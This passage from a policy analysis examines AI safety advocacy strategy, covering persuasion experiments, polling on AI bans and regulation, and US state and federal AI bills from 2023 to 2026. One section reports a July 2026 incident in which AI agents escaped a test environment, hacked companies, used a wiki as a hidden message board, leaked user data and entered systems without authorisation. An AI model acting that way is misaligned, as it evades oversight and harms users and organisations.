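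Congress could still delay or repeal the stricter rules, and companies would lobby hardest for this as the date approached. But advocates would be defending an existing law, which is easier than passing a new one because a federal bill can fail at many stages. The date would also give the agency time to hire staff. A trigger that fired before the agency was ready would produce a long halt or hurried approvals.

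The invented numbers give a rough idea of how reliable a trigger would need to be. Suppose a bill had a 10% chance of passing and would remove 40% of the risk if its stricter rules took effect in time. With a perfect trigger, the campaign would be worth 4 points. If the trigger worked 30% of the time, the campaign would be worth 1.2 points, the same as the strong campaign. So an unreliable trigger could be worth having if it made a strong law much easier to pass, but not if companies negotiated it down to an event that would never occur.

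### Dividing the work between groups

The groups in a movement can divide their work among several laws. One reason to do so is that each additional group working on the same bill usually adds less. If the first group to work on a modest bill raises its chance of passing from 20% to 40%, and the fifth raises it from 48% to 50%, the first contributes ten times as much. The fifth group might achieve more by working on a strong law, even if it thinks the modest bill is the movement's best single request.

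Groups also have different strengths. Former officials who can draft audit rules may have little to offer a protest movement, and a group with many volunteers but few lawyers may be better at building public pressure. Officials may find it easier to work with an organisation that always asks for the same kind of thing.

The arrangement works badly if the groups undermine each other. Those that want a ban can endorse the reporting duties and whistleblower protections in *Radical Optionality* without giving up much. Winter and Bullock are unlikely to endorse a ban in return, since they consider a ban on frontier development bad policy. A group that tells legislators a ban is absurd may also make it harder for other groups to get a meeting.

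Criticism from the other direction carries a similar risk. If legislators accept Westover and Sheffield's argument against judging models one at a time, they might replace Amodei's plan with something stronger, or they might do nothing. Critics can make a stronger plan more likely by proposing a specific amendment, such as one that keeps a model off the market when evaluators can't determine whether it is safe.

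Groups that disagree about the final goal can still work together on measures they both need. Winter and Bullock want trained officials and better information so that governments can decide later whether to restrict AI. An agency enforcing a training cap would need the same officials and would need to know who was planning the largest runs. Cooperation would become harder if a bill offered those things in exchange for permanent preemption of state laws, because groups that expect to need stronger state laws would lose more from the trade.

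## Experiments and surveys on public support for weak and strong rules

A modest law is worth much more if it makes a strong one easier to pass later. Researchers can't test whether it does by assigning laws to legislatures at random, but since the 1960s psychologists have tested something similar on members of the public by asking them for a small favour and then a large one. Other researchers have tested whether a radical group makes a moderate one more popular, and pollsters have asked Americans about several of the rules that advocates want.

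### Small requests before large ones

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without Pressure*, reported two experiments in which people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. The same person made both requests in the first experiment, but different people made them in the second, which is closer to AI policy because the group that wins a disclosure law may not be the one that later asks for licensing.

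Later results were weaker. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues pooled the first fifteen years of this research. Their review, which Dickens relied on, found mixed evidence, with some effects opposite to those predicted. Tybout, Sternthal and Calder (1983), in *Information availability as a determinant of multiple request effectiveness*, likewise found that making two requests could increase agreement, reduce it or have no effect.

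*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, another review of many experiments, found a correlation of 0.17 between getting the small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If an experiment has two groups of equal size and half of all participants agree to the large request, this correlation means that 58.5% of those who get the small request first agree, compared with 41.5% of the others.

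A shift of that size would decide many votes in an evenly divided legislature, but legislators often don't meet the conditions for it. The topic has to be prosocial (benefiting other people), and AI safety probably qualifies. The effect also depends on whether the researchers offered an incentive with the first request. According to the theory described in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, people feel committed by a small act if they were free to refuse and had no reason for it beyond goodwill. A member of Congress who votes for the FRONTIER Act because it overrides state laws, or because a party leader asked, has another reason, so the vote may do little to make the member favour a licensing law.

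A first request can also backfire. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies several psychological processes that a first request can set off, and argues that their combined effect determines whether the technique works. For example, people who say yes may start to see themselves as supporters of the cause, while people who feel pushed may resist the next request. Other researchers describe "slacktivism", in which a small gesture of support replaces further action. A legislator who votes for a transparency law mainly to look active on AI might likewise take no further action.

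### Large requests before smaller ones

The opposite method, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique, is to ask for something large, expect a refusal, and then ask for something smaller. An AI safety group would use it by asking for a limit on large training runs and then settling for audits.

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found a correlation of 0.15 for this method, and only when the second request came soon after the first. A group that asks for a cap this year and an audit law next year should therefore expect little benefit from it. To benefit, the group would have to ask for the audit law in the same meeting as the cap or soon afterwards.

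*The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a larger review, found a correlation of 0.126 across 78 results on verbal agreement. Across 39 results on behaviour, the correlation was 0.052, which was not statistically significant. In the same kind of evenly split experiment, these correlations would mean that about 56% of people promise to help after refusing a larger request, compared with 44% of the others, while about 53% and 47% actually help. A legislator who has just rejected a cap may be more willing to speak well of a transparency bill without being much more likely to vote for it.

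### Radical groups and moderate ones

Different groups in a movement can also make large and small demands at the same time. Researchers call the more radical group a radical flank. It might make the moderate group look reasonable, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments, with 1,116 participants on animal rights and 1,656 on climate change. Participants first read about one activist group. The researchers randomly varied the group's agenda and tactics separately to tell which mattered. In the climate experiment, the moderate agenda was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, and the radical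 ones were damaging companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it. The table shows the average ratings.

| First group's agenda and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
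| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group by an average of 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second. A radical agenda had no significant effect on that support in either experiment. It made participants identify more with the moderate group in the animal rights experiment, but the climate experiment did not confirm this.

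A group that lobbies peacefully for a ban on superintelligence has a radical agenda and moderate tactics, as in the third row. Support for the moderate group was higher in that row than in the first by 0.22 points in one experiment and 1.8 in the other, differences small enough to be due to chance. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the radical group itself was 4.46 with the moderate agenda and 2.53 with the radical one, a drop about twice as large as the one from radical tactics.

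It is unclear whether the public would see a ban on superintelligence as radical in this sense. Few people want to give up meat or petrol within a year, whereas a ban on superintelligence would take away nothing they now use. If most people already consider the demand reasonable, a group that makes it should lose much less support, but the demand would also do less to make other groups look moderate.

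Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design also favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which sharpened the contrast. They might have confused the groups if they had heard about them weeks apart. A movement's opponents can also deliberately present its groups as one, which nobody did in the experiments.

A British survey avoided some of this artificiality by following a real campaign. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, had YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again afterwards. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more tended to gain more sympathy for Friends of the Earth.

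But the radical group's demands did not benefit. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* includes a question on whether the government should stop granting new oil and gas licences, which was close to what Just Stop Oil wanted. Support for climate policies rose between the surveys, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. If anything, it rose less among them, though the difference could be chance. A United Nations climate conference took place during the same two weeks, and Social Change Lab thinks it explains most of the general rise. The conference could also explain part of the gain for Friends of the Earth, since people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protest.

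Other experiments had mixed results on whether moderates benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* studied 8,001 French adults, a much larger sample than in either American experiment, and found no gain for a moderate group. Blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure also reduced support for climate policies, and more extreme actions did more harm. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found a gain for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but in an American one with 455 people the radicals simply lost support.

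The evidence that radical protest damages the group's own image is more consistent. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme protests alienated people from the activists but not from climate action. Stanford Graduate School of Business summarises six experiments in which extreme protest made people identify less with causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a more favourable result. The researchers showed British adults real news articles about disruptive protests, chosen at random from two years of coverage, and the preliminary results on environmental attitudes were mostly positive.

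Nearly all of this research is about tactics, so it is useful to AI campaigners considering actions such as blocking a data centre's gates. But only Simpson and colleagues separated the size of a group's demand from the way it protested.

### Experiments on AI campaigns

Nobody seems to have published a radical flank experiment on AI groups. The closest research tests arguments rather than demands. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports testing campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

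This result is a problem for groups that want a cap on training runs, because their main argument is usually the risk of extinction. The test doesn't show that people reject strong rules, so these groups could still ask for a cap and give other reasons for it. But a group that campaigned on jobs might end up with a law on retraining workers instead of a cap.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The experiment also measured whether participants signed real petitions on Change.org, which is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. People knew little about AI, were pessimistic about its effect on jobs and wanted governments to act. But making AI a partisan issue reduced the potential to mobilise them. An advocacy group may therefore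 lose some support for its policy, weak or strong, if one party adopts it as its own.

### Polls that offer several rules

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned one of the most detailed polls on it. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

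Another 64% figure combines two answers to a question about superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

Respondents could support more than one of these policies. Since 73% supported heavy regulation and 64% a pause, at least 37% supported both. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) also shows that regulating AI like software ranked above the pause. Regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, which face far more rules than software, was about as popular as heavy regulation. Many respondents apparently wanted some kind of regulation and did not distinguish much between the options.

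The pollsters had also given respondents a summary of the debate over superhuman AI. Respondents read that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks. They also read supporters' arguments, but most voters will never read a summary like this before they form an opinion.

The institute emphasises that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. In Bryson Gillette's results, 72% of those with high knowledge scores opposed superhuman AI or wanted proof of safety first, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But part of the score came from knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who follows news about AI risks would do well on those questions, so the test itself produces part of the link between knowledge and caution.

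A poll from June 2026 is more useful for comparing weak and strong rules, because it made people choose. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that regularly polls on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels that people volunteer to join. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports three contests between ways to govern the most advanced systems:

- Mandatory safety and security standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
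- Mandatory standards beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The ban would have lasted only until research proved such systems safe. The institute thinks it beat no regulation more because people dislike an unregulated industry than because they want prohibition. A parallel question on local data centres supports this. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% wanted a ban, but only 38% wanted the same ban, in the same wording, when the alternative came with guardrails.

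However, the standards in the poll were more attractive than real ones might be. The question specified guardrails to prevent AI from being used to make biological weapons or from evading human control. If respondents assumed these would work, they had little reason to prefer a ban. Researchers such as Westover and Sheffield, who think nobody can reliably tell whether a model is dangerous, would dispute that assumption.

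### How the question changes support for a ban

Respondents to the same poll also agreed or disagreed with individual statements, and 82% agreed with one saying that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This proposal is very close to the temporary ban that was less popular than standards. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% agreed with the statement and also preferred standards to a ban.

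*AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, used a similar format. The Future of Life Institute apparently commissioned it, since the file name includes the institute's initials. Respondents rated the principle that superintelligence "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on how to build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly backs it. Forty-five percent strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed and 24% were unsure. They had just read several pairs of statements about whether humans should control AI, which may have made them more cautious.

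| Choice put to respondents | Share for a ban or conditional ban | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% | AI Policy Institute |
| Agree or disagree: no superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | 69% | *AI Principles* |
| Several options for superhuman AI, from never to as quickly as possible | 64% | Bryson Gillette |
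| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |

A group that campaigns for a ban and its opponents can therefore both correctly claim majority support, because most Americans support a ban and most prefer something milder. The last row is more relevant when Congress is considering a serious bill on standards, and the row above it when the only alternative to a ban is to do nothing.

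Even within *AI Principles*, the ban was less popular than weaker controls. While 69% strongly agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, only 45% strongly agreed with the ban. More people were also unsure about the ban (24%) than about the shutdown rule (14%).

Some of the agreement in such polls comes from people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. In a 2023 survey reported in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. These add up to 108%, so at least 8% agreed with both positions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes reducing this problem by asking both versions, reversing the answers to one, and averaging the two.

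The 2023 survey also includes the question closest to a training cap. In response, 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. Respondents did not have to consider where to set such a limit, which is the main difference between proposals for caps. Advocacy groups cannot use a poll to decide whether to ask for a cap of 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, since hardly any voters have a view on it.

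### Licences, tests and state laws

None of these polls described a full licensing law, but the AI Policy Institute's came close. In that poll, 68% of respondents preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs, while 20% preferred a light touch. Similarly, 65% preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Mandatory safety testing before release was supported by 71% and opposed by 13%. Among voters aged 18 to 34, only 50% supported mandatory review.

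In the institute's questions, rules that would let the government check a model were clearly more popular than leaving the decision to companies, so public opinion is not the main reason to prefer a transparency law to a licensing law. But the institute did not directly compare licensing with a transparency law, which might have satisfied some of the respondents who chose required review.

The poll also covered preemption. Only 16% wanted to stop states from regulating AI altogether, while 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely and 50% would let states regulate until Congress passes federal rules. Many in this last group might accept the FRONTIER Act, which replaces state duties with federal ones, so the poll is much stronger evidence of opposition to preemption without federal rules than of opposition to that bill.

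### Polls by news organisations

News organisations have less of a stake in particular AI laws than advocacy groups do, but their poll questions are less specific. A poll by the Associated Press and the NORC research centre found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Around three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought development was too fast, a much wider gap than the one to five points between the parties on the AI Policy Institute's questions about human control.

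CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that September. Most wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views do not necessarily contradict the majorities for a ban on superintelligence, because someone can want better medical tools and a lead over China while opposing superintelligence. But campaigners may lose support if their slogans sound like opposition to AI in general.

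Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, which a Democratic and a Republican polling firm conducted jointly. Eight in ten preferred careful development to a race with countries like China. For oversight, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. A federal licensing agency might therefore be less popular than the demand for caution suggests.

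### From public opinion to a vote in Congress

Voters can support a rule without caring much about it. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people that January and found that AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other over the previous year. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue.

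A legislator can lose votes by backing a policy that most voters support, if its opponents care more about it. Suppose 71% of voters support mandatory testing and 13% oppose it, as in that poll, and 2% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue (the last two figures are invented). A legislator who backs testing would then gain 1.4 percentage points and lose 2.6. The opponents might care more because they work for AI companies or own shares in them. Companies can also spend money on lobbying and campaigns, which polls don't measure.

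Some popular rules have failed to become law. California and New York legislators removed outside evaluation from their bills before passing them, although a large majority of voters nationally favour compulsory testing. To make its survey questions more realistic, the AI Policy Institute paired most policies with the strongest objection to them. But respondents read that objection only once, while legislators may hear it from lobbyists for months, along with threats to move jobs to another state.

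The experiments resemble lawmaking even less. None included legislators, and participants in the radical flank experiments usually answered minutes after reading about a protest. Social Change Lab's second survey came 10 to 15 days after its first. A transparency law would affect later AI laws over several years of elections, accidents and new models. Experiments this short cannot measure such effects.

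## The record of campaigns and bills, 2023 to 2026

Real campaigns last long enough to show effects that short experiments miss, and those on AI now cover almost four years.

### Licensing talk and the first reporting rule

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

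Licensing looked more achievable. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability, and Microsoft endorsed licences the same month. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that included an independent licensing body, but Congress never passed it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The companies endorsed licensing before there was a bill that could bind them, so their early support was a poor guide to how they would lobby later.

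President Biden asked for much less in Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

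Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, thinks advocates should have expected this. He had advised other groups to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, and an executive order has no sponsors. In his view, the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because a company could report that a model seemed dangerous and then release it. He also thinks that bypassing Congress made it harder to pass the laws that should have followed. Supporters of the order reply that Congress was not going to act soon, and that the order made safety tests more prominent and rules on training easier to discuss. The reporting rule was one of the mildest measures anyone had proposed, but it still did not survive a change of president.

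### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy made the most direct attempt to persuade Congress to adopt licensing. Its staff took their model bill from office to office, but no member introduced the whole bill. Green-Lowe has said he was never especially optimistic that it would pass quickly. His main plan was to have a bill ready, make sure legislators knew about it, and wait for a crisis.

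The drafting had some practical value. Congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new agency, so the Center had to work that out. It learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's technical standards body, did not want to enforce anything, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed such an office in December 2024, and the FRONTIER Act would put its new under secretary in the same department. The Center may have influenced these choices, but Commerce was an obvious candidate because it already handled chip exports.

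In May 2025 Green-Lowe appealed for donations and warned that the Center would have to close within about a month without them. The Center closed that year. He blamed the large donors to AI safety, who he thought spent too much on research. He estimated that about three people researched American AI governance for every one who advocated for it, which left nobody to take many good ideas to legislators. He rejected the usual reasons for waiting, which were that nobody yet knew which policies would help, how to campaign for them or where to find experienced politicians to lead the effort.

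He has a stake in this account, because he led the organisation that lost its funding. Donors may instead have doubted the Center's bill or its staff. But if he is right that money was the cause, the closure is weak evidence about whether Congress would ever accept licensing. The plan also needed more patience than its donors had, and the Center closed about a year before the sort of crisis it had prepared for.

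### One veto and several state laws

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode and Economic Security California sponsored it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk and more than 100 employees of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

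Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, and Wiener made many of them in August 2024, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Both houses passed the weakened bill by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

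Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it selected models by their cost and size although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which also selects models by size. He was not necessarily inconsistent, because a crude threshold does less damage in a disclosure law like SB 53 than in one that creates liability, as SB 1047 would have. But advocates who took the veto message literally and spent the year designing a better threshold would have worked on the wrong problem.

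Wiener also wrote SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote. OpenAI and Meta opposed it much less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047.

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained of unclear definitions and doubted that a company would get a chance to correct a faulty safety plan before the state acted. Governor Hochul agreed to sign only after the sponsors accepted changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI then supported the amended act. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that included the yearly audits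 California and New York had dropped.

The same request failed in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill with California's thresholds and reporting deadline, plus a child protection plan for large chatbots. It cleared a House committee unanimously. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. It does not seem to have hurt Fiefia politically, since he beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary in June. He plans to bring the bill back next session, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

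The White House letter was part of a wider effort against state AI laws. After the Senate voted down a ten-year bar on such laws in July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI used for decisions about things like jobs and loans, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Advocates who win a law may therefore need to keep staff to defend it.

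### The escape from OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI later admitted its agents had also used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a private Australian government health portal. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing error.

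Advocates had warned of such events for years, mostly with laboratory examples, and could now point to victims. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not call for an immediate halt, so people with quite different views of the danger could sign it.

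The legislators behind the state laws also raised their demands. On 3 September, the lead sponsors in California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to immediately negotiate a common limit on their pace of development, with outside verification. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, say that coordinating this pace is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They addressed the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

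Their statement shows that these five did not lose interest after passing a weak law, as some worry politicians will. But they were the most committed legislators in their states, and Wiener had asked for more in 2024 than he got in 2025. Members who merely voted for the laws would be a better test, but nobody has asked them whether they are still interested.

Nine days later Amodei called for slower development in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Trump rejected the idea on 14 September and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

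Congress was more worried than the president but acted hardly any faster. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills. In mid-September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on safeguards. Johnson had said that AI legislation could not be rushed. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven bills from the Great American AI Act package had cleared a House committee that summer, but none had reached the floor. Some readers of the AI Futures Project's blog expected a crisis to produce emergency legislation, which has not yet happened. However, nobody died in the July breach, whereas Congress passed its emergency bills in 2001 and 2020 soon after people had died.

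### How the FRONTIER Act got stronger

The FRONTIER Act is the best recent example of advocates bargaining over a modest bill. Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a draft on 4 June 2026. Technology companies praised its three-year preemption clause, and consumer groups attacked it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

AI safety groups mostly sided with the consumer groups, even though the draft included the audits and safety frameworks that many safety groups wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts, and its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft protected too little to justify overriding the states, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year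 preemption of state laws* (2026). Less than two weeks later, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause.

The sponsors rewrote it in seven weeks. The version that they introduced on 23 July preempted state law only on catastrophic risk, and most of the critics came round to some degree. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, now backs the bill. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying* collects favourable statements from nine organisations and several individuals:

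- Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it by far the best AI safety bill that anyone had introduced anywhere, though he expected passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift".
- Secure AI Now called it the strongest federal bill on frontier AI so far.
- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits, supported it but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.
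- Encode considered it a step in the right direction, with important problems left to fix.
- The Foundation for American Innovation liked it because it was light and left most of the industry alone.

Americans for Responsible Innovation did not join them. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the group mainly objected that companies would themselves decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justified its release.

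The Hugging Face breach probably does not explain the rewriting, most of which took place before the public knew about the breach, although one sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, mentioned that week's escape when the bill came out. More likely, the draft was rewritten because critics whom Trahan wanted as allies had refused to endorse it. If groups had accepted the June text straight away, they would have got a worse bill. Salib's advice to take a reasonable bill when it comes is still sound, but it leaves open how long to bargain first.

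The incident affected later demands. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, pressed for new language on containing AI agents and for a committee vote in September. That vote did not take place, and Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

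On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a stronger version. It would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, so California could keep or pass stricter rules. It would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December and that Trahan might proceed without him. The full text of the new version is not yet public, and the July version will die in committee when the present Congress ends.

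Industry support may also weaken, because stricter state laws could survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies and wants a single national standard, was not among the organisations that Trahan quoted in July. Trahan's new version is what many safety groups asked for in June, but it may lose the support of the bill's Republican author.

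### Bills that ask for more

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has much narrower support. Sanders and Casar introduced it in both houses, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, co-sponsored it. Its endorsements came largely from individuals, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said in the Los Angeles Times that companies "shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. No Republican has sponsored the bill, and it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

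The sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won in November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Other politicians have since borrowed from it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

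Two bipartisan bills would also require more than disclosure. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, reviving a requirement that the states had abandoned. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It comes close to licensing, because developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before release, wait 30 to 60 days for a review and generally follow the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Both bills are in committee.

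Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary version of such reviews and explicitly ruled out a compulsory one. Two members of Congress, one from each party, are now asking for the compulsory version, five months after the White House rejected it. Gottheimer's case for his bill is about national security and cyberattacks, and the summer's hacking incidents explain it at least as well as a radical flank effect from the Sanders bill does. The timing fits either explanation, since Gottheimer announced his bill after those incidents and two weeks after Sanders and Casar announced theirs.

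### Anthropic's essays and its lobbying

After Amodei's essay of 30 November, advocates had to decide whether to treat Anthropic as an ally. Bullock praised the essay but gave more weight to the company's past lobbying, which he thought fit a company that wants to reach recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible. Some at Anthropic apparently regard its October draft bill as a mistake, but Bullock did not find it plausible that a company that wanted a strong law had written such a weak one by accident. He predicted in Common Dreams that Anthropic would keep opposing strong federal and state laws, and said he would love to be wrong.

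The record is more mixed than he suggests. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic irritated the White House that year by lobbying members of Congress against the bar on state AI laws. Anthropic also supported all three state disclosure laws, and Amodei says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company that wanted no oversight would not have done these things.

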